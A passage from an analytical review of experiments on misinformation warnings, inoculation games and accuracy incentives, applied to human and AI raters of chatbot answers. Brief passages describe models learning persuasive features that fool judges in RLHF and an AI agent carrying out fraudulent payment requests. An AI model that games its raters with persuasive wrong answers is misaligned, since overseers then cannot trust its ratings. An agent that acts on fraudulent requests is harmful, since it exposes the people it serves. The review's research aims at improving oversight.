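In the 2019 survey, trust in false items fell while trust in true items hardly moved. This is limited evidence of sharper judgment, because the survey contained only two true items, which reported that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average, and a short game was unlikely to make them doubt either. The false items, such as a report that a salary dispute would delay the next season of *Game of Thrones*, were much easier to doubt.

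The 2020 experiment used more obscure true items, such as a report that the Super Bowl's overnight television ratings were the lowest in ten years. People gave the true items the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 survey. With these items, Bad News lowered trust in both true and false news and did not clearly improve people's ability to tell them apart.

The gain for Go Viral! in the table could also be explained without any effect of the game. The "after" figures combine a test straight after the game with one a week later, and the later test used different, easier items. Discrimination hadn't improved on the first test, and by the second it had improved among the Tetris players as well.

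Across all five studies, discrimination improved by 0.08 standard deviations more in the groups that played one of the two games than in the control groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. Bias increased by 0.41 standard deviations more in the game groups, a statistically significant and fairly solid result. The discrimination result is less certain. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38, so the reanalysis did not show that the games improved discrimination, but it couldn't rule out a modest gain.

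The reanalysis also includes a comparison of two sets of items from one experiment. Bad News made players stricter about the more ambiguous set but had almost no effect on the easier one. If raters respond in the same way, a warning will change few of their verdicts on obvious cases and will mostly affect the answers they are unsure about, including difficult answers that are correct.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent replication that supports the overall finding. Four teams of undergraduates repeated the 2020 experiment with 353 participants, using eight true tweets instead of three. Bad News lowered belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true ones by 0.51. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but there was no such difference overall. AUC didn't improve, and the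 data favoured no effect on discrimination over some effect by about eight to one.

Lessons in manipulation may have reduced belief in true news because the experiments themselves taught people to be suspicious, though the evidence for this is mixed. In Graham and colleagues' replication, 24 of the 32 tweets were false, and a participant who noticed this would sensibly have become stricter. But the Tetris players saw the same mixture and changed much less, and the Go Viral! experiments used equal numbers of true and false items.

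Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also suggest that players may learn to spot the techniques but then find them in true news as well. Reputable newspapers use emotional headlines, and an analysis of six found their COVID-19 coverage highly polarised. A player who has learned that emotional language is a sign of manipulation may recognise it correctly and still misjudge whether the story is true. Raters face the same problem with confident wording and long lists of citations, because correct answers have them too.

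### A general warning without a game

The games contain much more than a warning. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed some participants a general warning about misleading information on social media before asking them to judge the accuracy of headlines. This is closer to the notice that a developer might put at the top of a rating task. The false headlines came from dubious websites and the true ones from mainstream news organisations.

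The warning lowered belief in both false and true headlines. Clayton and colleagues concluded that such warnings could "increase distrust in legitimate information". They compared average belief and didn't calculate d′ or AUC, so their result doesn't show that discrimination stayed exactly the same. A test with only false headlines would not have detected the drop in belief in true ones.

The same experiment tested "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels on individual false headlines. Unlike a general warning, these labels lowered belief in the headlines that carried them without affecting belief in unlabelled ones, true or false. This was possible only because somebody had already checked the headlines, and a developer who already knew which answers were wrong wouldn't need raters to find them.

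Whether extra strictness does harm depends partly on how sceptical people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In 298 of these results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203, they made more errors on true news than on false news, which means they were already somewhat too sceptical. A general warning would increase this imbalance.

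Raters of AI answers may instead start out too lenient. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the factual errors, so a stricter criterion might at least bring the number of answers they approve closer to the number that are correct.

### Two larger analyses with opposite results

Several leading researchers on inoculation have since reported a much more favourable result. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without making participants more sceptical or more credulous overall. The analysis measured discrimination and bias separately, so it avoids the objection that it looked only at false items.

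*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, reports almost the reverse. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares interventions through the control groups they share, even if no experiment tested them against each other. It used individual participants' data from 30 experiments, with a total sample of 30,530. Its main analysis used only 19,260 data points, 9,228 of them from control groups. The table gives the average change relative to those groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive change in criterion means that people became stricter.

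| Intervention | Data points | Change in d′ | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | 1,246 | 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | 0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.050 (−0.091 to 0.198) | 0.106 (0.016 to 0.201) |
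| Reminder to think about accuracy | 1,150 | 0.044 (−0.101 to 0.203) | 0.002 (−0.091 to 0.086) |
| Feedback | 57 | 0.145 (−0.206 to 0.514) | 0.208 (−0.085 to 0.525) |

Media literacy here means teaching people how to judge news, for example by looking at its source. Like inoculation, it made people stricter without a clear gain in discrimination. But the lower end of its interval for d′ is almost exactly zero, so the data lean towards a small benefit. The result for feedback is too imprecise to support any useful conclusion about practice with corrections.

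### How the analyses can disagree

The disagreement is partly about which studies count. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 of Simchon and colleagues' experiments came from their own extended research group. He praises the work's open data and preregistration, but argues that adding more experiments doesn't remove any flaw they share, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise once someone has learned the signs. He also notes that an independent study published in 2024 found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

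The network meta-analysis drew on a wider search of the literature, but its supplement shows that inoculation supplied under 4% of the data points in the main analysis. The wider search therefore doesn't make it the stronger test of inoculation. The interval for inoculation's effect on d′ includes a gain of 0.14, about two-thirds of the estimated gain from payment. The headline figure of 30,530 comes from an extended analysis that added tests taken before the intervention and at later dates. That analysis included more data on inoculation, but still only a small share of the total.

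The choice of news items could produce either better discrimination or general distrust. In many of the Bad News experiments, the researchers wrote the false items themselves and built one of the game's techniques into each. People who have learned to spot those techniques will discriminate better if the true items avoid them, but will distrust both kinds of item if the true items use them too. If the false items don't use the techniques, the game may have no effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report that Bad News changed neither discrimination nor bias in another of their experiments, which used a larger set of real items from the internet.

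*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that encouraged people to judge information by its accuracy. It improved their judgments of false statements that favoured delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, with no comparable change for true statements or for false statements that supported action. The effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it shows that inoculation doesn't have to lower belief in everything.

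Researchers also differ in whether they ask participants if an item is manipulative or if it is true. The two questions can have different correct answers, because a true story may use fear to attract readers. If someone rates such a story as more manipulative after playing Go Viral!, they may be judging its style better, but an analysis that sorts items by truth will count the change as a mistake. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, developed five short videos that likewise teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as emotionally manipulative language. Measuring whether viewers recognise the techniques is a fair test of the videos, but it doesn't show whether viewers would be better at choosing true answers.

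Question wording probably isn't the main explanation for the Bad News results. The original experiment asked about reliability. Graham and colleagues asked about truth or accuracy instead, and trust in the false tweets still fell. They also cite earlier evidence that ratings don't differ significantly between questions about accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness.

The statistical methods also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each participant, often from only two or three true items, and then compared eight groups that had played one of the two games with five control groups. Small gains are easy to miss this way. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together, so that each estimate draws on the others. With 37,025 people, this model can detect an average gain too small to detect in most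 of the individual experiments.

The network meta-analysis converted ratings into judgments of true or false. A 4 on a seven-point scale is neither, so the researchers treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded the participants who gave them. Exclusions came to about 28% overall. This is worrying in a study of warnings, because a warning may well move a rating from 6 to 4, and the exclusions could remove more people from the warned group than from the control group. The researchers ran a check using only scales without a midpoint, but it included no inoculation data, so it couldn't show whether the exclusions had affected the inoculation result.

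In 2021, the researchers who tested Go Viral! acknowledged that trust in true news sometimes fell, but thought the effect was small and variable enough to come from the particular items used. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also point to the items, but to explain the apparent gains in discrimination. They argue that the true items were too obvious or the later items too easy. Simchon and colleagues reply with far more data and conclude, in a passage that Stafford quotes, that inoculation can be used "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust".

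That conclusion seems too strong, because Graham and colleagues found that belief in true and false tweets fell by nearly the same amount. The claim that inoculation only ever breeds distrust also seems too strong. A reasonable reading is that inoculation can improve discrimination somewhat when false items use the techniques it teaches and true items mostly don't, and that otherwise it tends to make people stricter. A developer's first step would therefore be to compare a model's correct and wrong answers to see whether any persuasive technique is more common in the wrong ones.

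### Paying people to be right

In the network meta-analysis, only payment for accuracy clearly improved discrimination, and it did so without making people stricter. The unwarned rater in the earlier illustration approves 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The average effect of payment would change these figures to about 83% and 56%, and the average effect of inoculation would change them to about 77% and 56%. Someone who counted only approved wrong answers would think the two worked equally well. In a choice between a correct and a wrong answer, the paid rater would pick the correct one about 71% of the time instead of 66%, while inoculation would make almost no difference.

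Participants learned nothing from a payment about how false stories persuade, so they must have had some ability they weren't using. They may have read more carefully or thought for longer before answering. Some may also have stopped rating headlines according to their political loyalties, which would help less with the many AI answers that have nothing to do with politics. The gain was about 0.33 smaller for people over 50 than for those aged 18 to 29, a difference larger than the average gain.

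Raters are often paid for finishing a task, not for judging it correctly. Hosking and colleagues paid a fixed sum for each pair of answers checked, which rewards speed. A developer could instead mix in some answers that experts have already checked, without telling raters which ones, and pay a bonus for correct verdicts on those. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would be cheaper but risky, because when most of them fall for the same persuasive wrong answer, the bonus goes to those who approve it.

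If most of the checked answers are correct and every right verdict earns the same amount, raters can earn more by approving everything than by judging carefully, just as they can score higher on accuracy. The developer could prevent this by using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, or by basing the bonus on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, where raters can't approve both.

Even a well-designed bonus may not be enough against a persuasive model. Wen and colleagues paid readers more for correct verdicts, yet the readers made more errors after the model was trained than before. Every reader had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it. But they were already using all the time they had, so a longer time limit or a way to search the passage might have helped them more than a larger bonus.

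## Teaching people the persuasion strategies behind false claims

The false-news games teach a handful of techniques that their designers chose. A lesson might work better if it taught the strategies most common in false claims and pointed out that they appear in true claims too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested such a lesson on people and on AI models.

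### From fact-checked claims to 13 groups

The researchers took 214,646 claims in 51 languages, from January 2019 to April 2024, from ClaimReview, a database in which fact-checking organisations record the claims they have examined. GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, read each claim in its original language and listed up to five persuasion tactics, which produced about 28,000 different labels. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies and sorted 37 of them into 13 groups, using existing theories of persuasion.

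Six groups follow the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence: authority, social proof (other people believe it), scarcity, liking, unity (an appeal to a shared identity) and consistency with what the audience already thinks. Three cover hiding, distorting and fabricating information. The other four use emotion: fear, vivid imagery, conspiracy theories and general emotional appeals.

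Authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims, fear in 30% and conspiracy theories in 5.5%. Some strategies tended to appear together. For example, conspiracy theories appeared with fear and with fabricated information more often than expected by chance.

These percentages describe claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, and they rated 76% of them false and only 4% true. The figures therefore show how common a strategy is in false claims, but not whether it is rarer in true ones. Someone who learns that 65% of these claims appeal to authority still doesn't know whether such an appeal makes a claim more likely to be false.

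### Five briefings, tested on people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned US adults to five groups. One group received no briefing. Another received an accuracy prompt, which asked them to consider whether each claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge. A third took the strategy lesson. They read about the 13 groups of persuasion strategies, how common each is and which ones occur together, then practised spotting them in three claims, with feedback.

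The fourth group took the same lesson and then read a reminder that such strategies concern "how a claim is communicated", and that spotting one doesn't settle whether the claim is true. It also included a note that true claims can appeal to emotion or authority too, and advice to treat a strategy as one signal among others. Guo and colleagues call the lesson and reminder together the full briefing. The last group read only the reminder.

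The analysis covers 749 people, who each rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true statements about recent events, such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The other 13 were false, and GPT-4o had written them about the same events.

| Briefing | People | Mean rating of true claims | Mean rating of false claims | Discernment gap | AUC |
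|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Reminder only | 155 | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy prompt | 154 | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Strategy lesson | 140 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Full briefing | 145 | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The discernment gap was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, but the difference was not significant (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a fairly useful one.

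The effect looks slightly better when measured by AUC, the chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one, which rose from 76% to 80%. If the evidence for true and false claims follows bell curves of equal width, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.19, which is close to the average gain from paying people to be accurate. But the result's statistical significance depends on the researchers' reasonable decision to exclude three people who had entered through a leaked survey link with made-up identities. The p-value was .047 without them and .20 with them.

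Belief in true claims hardly differed between the groups. The full briefing had an estimated effect of 0.00 points on belief in true claims (interval −0.22 to 0.22), while belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points. People therefore showed no sign of general distrust, a better result than in the independent replication of Bad News.

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) on claims about topics that participants called unfamiliar, but by only 0.04 (−0.43 to 0.50) on familiar topics. This is the most encouraging result for raters, who often judge answers on subjects they know little about. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so knowledge about persuasion is more useful to them. A test planned in advance confirmed that the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = .0004), though it covered all five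 groups together and not just this comparison. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings.

It isn't clear that knowledge of the strategies produced these gains. Participants explained every rating in their own words, and those given the full briefing named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for those given no briefing. People can respond to a cue without mentioning it, but the long briefing may also just have made them more careful. The median participant took 33 minutes with the full briefing and 26 with none, and no group read an equally long text about something else. More people dropped out of the two groups that took the lesson (15%, against 8% elsewhere), so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

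There is even less evidence that the reminder helped people. Adding it to the lesson widened the gap by 0.12 points, which was not significant, and people who read only the reminder did no better than people who read nothing. The lesson alone hadn't lowered belief in true claims, so the reminder had no visible harm to prevent.

### Why the test favoured the lesson

The researchers had GPT-4o write the full set of 240 false claims in five ways, with an equal number from each. In one, the model received no guidance about persuasion. In the other four, it received a list of persuasion strategies, sometimes with figures on how common they were and which ones to combine. Those instructions came from the same analysis as the lesson.

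The 40 true claims are mostly plain facts, such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum or the time when the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge lost power. Strategies such as fear were presumably much more common in the false claims, partly because the researchers had put them there. Inoculation against false news seems most likely to help people tell true claims from false ones under these conditions, yet the average gain was small and uncertain. That is a reason to expect only modest gains elsewhere.

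The plain style of the true claims also weakens the finding about distrust. Someone who has just learned to be wary of appeals to fear and conspiracy has little reason to doubt a dry sentence about electoral votes. The experiment shows that people kept believing true claims that looked trustworthy, but it provides much less evidence about true claims that are frightening, emotional or surprising.

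### The same briefings given to AI models

Developers often use AI models in place of human raters, so it also matters whether a warning improves a model's judgment. Guo and colleagues gave the five briefings to GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and had it rate all 280 claims while answering as each of 50 simulated US adults. For the two briefings that included the strategy lesson, the model also had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it.

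The model's discernment gap was 0.77 points with no briefing, 1.61 with the lesson and 2.06 with the full briefing. Its AUC was 0.68, 0.82 and 0.81. The lesson improved the model's ability to rank true claims above false ones much more than it had improved people's. Adding the reminder moved the average ratings further apart but didn't improve the ranking, so looking only at the gap would overstate the reminder's benefit.

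Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, responded differently. The table covers the 40 true claims and the 105 false ones for which the model reported having no factual basis.

| Briefing to Gemini 2.5 Flash | True claims | False claims | Discernment gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
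| Strategy lesson | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

For this model, the lesson alone was worse than general distrust would have been, because it lowered the ratings of true claims but not of false ones. One possible reason is that the 48 strategies include precise detail and appeals to authority, and many of the true claims contained these too, such as FBI crime figures and counts of missiles. With the reminder added, the model rated true claims slightly higher than it had with no briefing and false claims almost a point lower.

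This is the best evidence for the reminder, but the models received a longer version than people did. The longer version also told them to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, to ask whether the claim was accurate, and to reserve scepticism for claims that were both full of persuasion strategies and implausible. Any of these instructions could explain the result. Guo and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with people that is consistent with this: inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt. The 50 simulated adults are also one model answering 50 times, so the results look precise but are weak evidence of how a third model would respond.

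Another test by the same team resembles the problem in RLHF, where a model can learn what its judges find convincing. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims, and GPT-4o-mini rated them while simulating 100 adults. Average believability was 2.68 when GPT-4o had no guidance and 2.94 when it was told which strategies to combine. Giving the judge the full briefing lowered believability by 0.60 on average, more than the 0.26 gained from that guidance. But every claim was false, so a judge that had only become stricter would have produced the same result.

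### Other warnings to AI judges

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination and criterion separately. After reading one of several texts, three AI judges rated the credibility of guidance from public agencies and of narratives that other models had written on request to be misleading. The table gives each judge's AUC, with the change in criterion in brackets (a positive number means stricter).

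| Text before the ratings | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Bare warning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |
| Call for scepticism | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |
| Warning with examples written by AI | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
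| Warning with examples from fact-checkers | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |

Kanaan and colleagues conclude that most of the texts changed the criterion more than discrimination. This may have little to do with persuasion, since the unrelated message made all three judges at least as strict as the bare warning did. Researchers who compare a warning with no text could therefore mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of the warning.

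The bare warning did better than that general conclusion suggests. Assuming again that the bell curves are equally wide, it raised Gemma's d′ by about 0.30, more than it raised the criterion. For Llama, d′ and the criterion changed by about the same amount, and for GPT-OSS the criterion changed much more than d′.

These results are a doubtful measure of the ability to tell true from false. Two people checked 150 of the supposedly misleading narratives and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. A higher AUC in this experiment means that a judge was better at separating AI-written narratives from official guidance, which it could have done by style alone.

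Kanaan and colleagues also gave models that can take actions 196 false notices, such as fake payment demands, along with genuine counterparts. A warning about fraud cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If the legitimate requests count as hits and the harmful ones as false alarms, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 while the criterion rose from −0.34 to 0.76. The same warning had improved the model's credibility ratings. A judge can therefore get better at identifying suspicious messages and still act as though it had only become more cautious.

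The study closest to the raters' task is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). AI judges had to choose the correct answer from a pair, and each warning named a specific weakness, such as a tendency to favour answers with academic citations. The citation warning included the instruction to "ignore the style, tone, and presence or absence of references". With it, accuracy rose from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71% to 83% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4 26B. A similar warning about confident wording raised accuracy by about four points for the two weaker judges and made no difference to Claude, which was already right 99% of the time.

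These are large gains, but in every pair the researchers had added invented citations to the wrong answer and rewritten the correct one in a casual or hesitant style. A judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the warned judges had learned to ignore citations or to count them against an answer. In real ratings, counting them against an answer would put well-sourced correct answers at a disadvantage.

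AI judges can't simply substitute for people either. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five AI judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. An instruction to disregard formatting therefore has a much larger preference to correct in those four models than in these two people.

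### Cues in false news and cues in AI answers

A cue is useful only insofar as it is more common in wrong items than in correct ones. Suppose that 30% of false news items and 5% of true ones appeal to fear, and that half of all items are false. An item that appeals to fear is then false 86% of the time (30 out of every 35). Now suppose that 90% of an AI model's wrong answers and 85% of its correct ones cite sources, and that half of its answers are wrong. An answer that cites sources is then wrong 51% of the time, so noticing the sources barely helps the rater judge the answer. Only the 30% comes from Guo and colleagues' data, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures.

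Most of the 13 groups would give a rater little to look for. An AI model's answer about tax law seldom stirs up fear, hints at a conspiracy or sets one group against another. It does share appeals to authority, technical language and precise detail with false news, but good answers have these too. A rater who had taken the strategy lesson could correctly label the two sources in the answer about Finland as an appeal to authority, but the same label would fit a correct answer that cited two sources for New Zealand.

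Telling raters to distrust sources could take away something useful, because a source, unlike a confident tone, gives them something to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect AI suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept the correct ones and less likely to accept the incorrect ones.

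Guo and colleagues' method may apply better to model answers than their list does. A developer could have another model label the persuasive features of answers that experts have already checked, merge the labels as Guo and colleagues did, and then compare the correct answers with the wrong ones. If no feature were more common in the wrong answers, raters should spend the training time checking facts instead. If one were, a program could probably look for it with less effort than people could.

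### A draft briefing for raters

A briefing that puts these findings to use might read:

> Some of the answers you are about to rate are wrong, and many of the wrong ones read as well as the correct ones. Confident wording, precise detail, neat formatting and a long list of sources don't show whether an answer is true, so don't raise or lower your rating because of them. Don't prefer an answer just because it sounds unsure, either. Find the claim that matters most to the user's question. If the answer cites a source for it, open the source, find the relevant sentence and check that it covers the same place, time and people. If the answer cites no source, look the claim up. If you can't settle the question in the time you have, choose "could not check".

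Raters would then get feedback after each of four practice answers: one confident and correct, one confident and wrong, one hesitant and correct, and one hesitant and wrong.

None of the experiments above tested this briefing, or anything very close to it, on people rating AI answers. The briefing's second paragraph adapts the reminder, which had no detectable effect on people judging news but helped one of two AI models tell true claims from false ones. Yin and colleagues' warnings contain similar advice, but only AI judges read them. It is unknown whether people can disregard a confident tone when asked, or whether some would start penalising it even when told not to.

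The experiments with sources suggest that the third paragraph is sensible, but they compared people who had sources with people who didn't, and did not test an instruction to open them. Following the instruction also takes time, and a rater who has three minutes may skip it. The "could not check" option might reduce the number of guesses used to train the reward model, or raters might use it to avoid hard questions. The practice has not been tested separately either, since Guo and colleagues did not separate the effect of their three practice claims from that of the lesson.

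A first trial could compare raters who read the whole briefing, raters who read it without the second paragraph, and raters who read an unrelated text of the same length. All would judge pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, including pairs in which only one answer sounds confident. If the briefed raters improved when only the wrong answer sounded confident but did worse when only the correct one did, they would have learned to dislike confidence.

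## A one-line warning shown with AI answers

Many chatbots display a much shorter warning than the briefing above, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, a general warning about misleading news lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. An early experiment with AI answers had a more encouraging result.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had 419 US adults each rate the accuracy of 18 AI answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor error and six a major one. For 212 participants, every answer came with the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw the answers without it.

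The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions used to test AI models. They had GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, answer each one and checked the answers by hand. The model then rewrote each answer twice, once with minor fabrications and once with major ones. No participant saw the same question twice, but each question appeared with all three versions of its answer across the experiment, so differences in topic can't explain why people rated the correct answers higher.

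### How far the ratings moved

| Type of answer | Mean rating without warning | Mean rating with warning | Gap from correct answers, without warning | Gap from correct answers, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 1.70 |

The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of wrong answer but did not change the ratings of correct answers. If it had lowered all three by the same amount, the gaps between them would have stayed the same. The effect of the warning therefore depended on the type of answer, and this interaction, as statisticians call it, was statistically significant (p = .008).

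The interaction was also small, with a partial eta squared of .01, meaning that it accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings that remained once the other effects had been removed. The figure for the type of answer was .59, so whether an answer was correct affected ratings far more than whether a warning accompanied it. The effect looks more useful when measured by the gaps themselves, since the warning widened the gap for minor errors by about a quarter and the gap for major errors by a fifth.

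### Testing for sharper judgment

Higham and colleagues showed that a wider gap between mean ratings can come from a change in how people use the scale. Nahar and colleagues also report how often participants judged each type of answer correctly and how often they were unsure, which allows a better test.

| Type of answer | Judged accurate, without and with warning | Judged inaccurate, without and with warning |
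|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% and 72% | 9% and 8% |
| Minor error | 50% and 46% | 25% and 32% |
| Major error | 27% and 23% | 48% and 57% |

If the warning had only made people stricter, by enough to cut approval of minor errors from 50% to 46%, approval of correct answers would have fallen from 72% to about 69%, assuming bell curves of equal width. The same calculation using major errors predicts about 67% approval of correct answers. Actual approval stayed at 72%. General distrust could have lowered it, since more than a quarter of the ratings of correct answers were something other than approval. Unlike the true items in the early Bad News survey, these answers were not too obvious to doubt.

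If only "accurate" verdicts count as approval, d′ rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for minor errors and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones. If "unsure" also counts as approval, d′ rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor errors and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. The criterion became stricter by less than 0.1 in every case. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's ratings instead of measuring each person's discrimination. If we treat all the ratings as independent, each gain has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.09, so chance could easily explain the two smaller gains but probably not the two larger ones.

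The warning seems to have helped mostly by making people readier to call a doubtful answer wrong. It did less to stop them from approving wrong answers. If the gain carried over to a choice between a correct answer and one with a minor error, the rate at which people pick the correct one would rise from 66% to about 69% on the smaller estimate, or from 69% to about 74% on the larger.

### Likes, dislikes and shares

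Participants could like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy. The like and dislike buttons resemble chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect feedback that developers can use in training.

The warning raised dislikes from 25% to 30% for answers with minor errors and from 44% to 52% for those with major errors, while dislikes of correct answers stayed at 10%. Nahar and colleagues found no significant effect on likes or shares. Shares barely changed, at about 13% overall. Likes fell from 55% to 49% for minor errors and from 36% to 32% for major ones, and stayed at 71% for correct answers. A useful warning would produce this pattern, but the data are too noisy to establish an effect on likes or to rule one out.

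A developer who trains on this feedback but counts only thumbs-up would lose the clearest benefit of the warning. If a like counts as +1, a dislike as −1 and no reaction as 0, the average score for an answer with a minor error falls from 0.30 without the warning to 0.19 with it, while a correct answer scores about 0.61 either way. The correct answer's lead therefore grows from 0.31 to 0.42. But warned participants liked more of the answers with minor errors than they disliked, so a system that rewarded positive scores would still reward those errors.

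### Errors written to order

The experiment's main weakness is that GPT-3.5 didn't make these errors by itself. The researchers instructed it to play a game in which it won by producing convincing fabrications. One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The correct answer was white. The minor error was pale violet, introduced with "Surprisingly", and the major error was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Another major error was that Napoleon was 7 feet 2 inches tall.

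A participant could catch some of these from common sense or from the sensational wording. A warning that made people suspicious of such wording would therefore raise d′ even if they checked no facts. Real persuasive wrong answers, like the one about Finland, usually lack these clues. Not all the minor errors were easy to catch, since unwarned participants judged half of them accurate, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from errors with such clues.

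Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the warning was more apt than it would be for a good model. The high error rate also made the gain in accuracy larger, with the share of correct verdicts rising from 49% to 54%. If 80% of the answers had been correct and the rest had contained minor errors, the same response rates would have given 63% without the warning and 64% with it. People might also respond differently to the warning if most of the answers seemed correct.

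According to the ethics statement, participants knew that the texts came from a machine and could include fabrications. This presumably applied to both groups, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a reminder beside every answer. The effect might have been larger compared with people who had been told nothing. The experiment doesn't show that a single notice at the start of a session would work as well.

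Nahar and colleagues add that their participants, who were recruited online and fairly well educated, may have been better than most people at telling truth from falsehood. A warning can make people try harder, but they still won't catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is a pilot study in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025). It used 18 history questions with correct answers, minor errors and major errors, and compared no warning, ChatGPT's standard warning and a warning tailored to each error. Accuracy was higher with the standard warning than with no warning on minor errors (81% vs. 64%) and major errors (69% vs. 56%), but slightly lower on correct answers (97% vs. 100%). This agrees in direction with the 2024 result, but only 18 people took part across the three groups, and the difference on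 correct answers probably comes from a single mistake. Accuracy was highest with the tailored warnings, at 89% on minor errors and 81% on major ones. But those warnings depended on a program that had already found the error, and one participant asked why it didn't just give the right answer.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, updated the planted errors by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write them. Their 599 participants still rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The experiment didn't include a warning, so it doesn't show whether one would help with these newer errors. Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, which complicates the use of thumbs-up feedback. A warning might improve judgments of accuracy without changing that preference, and training on satisfaction would then still favour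 guessing over admitting ignorance.

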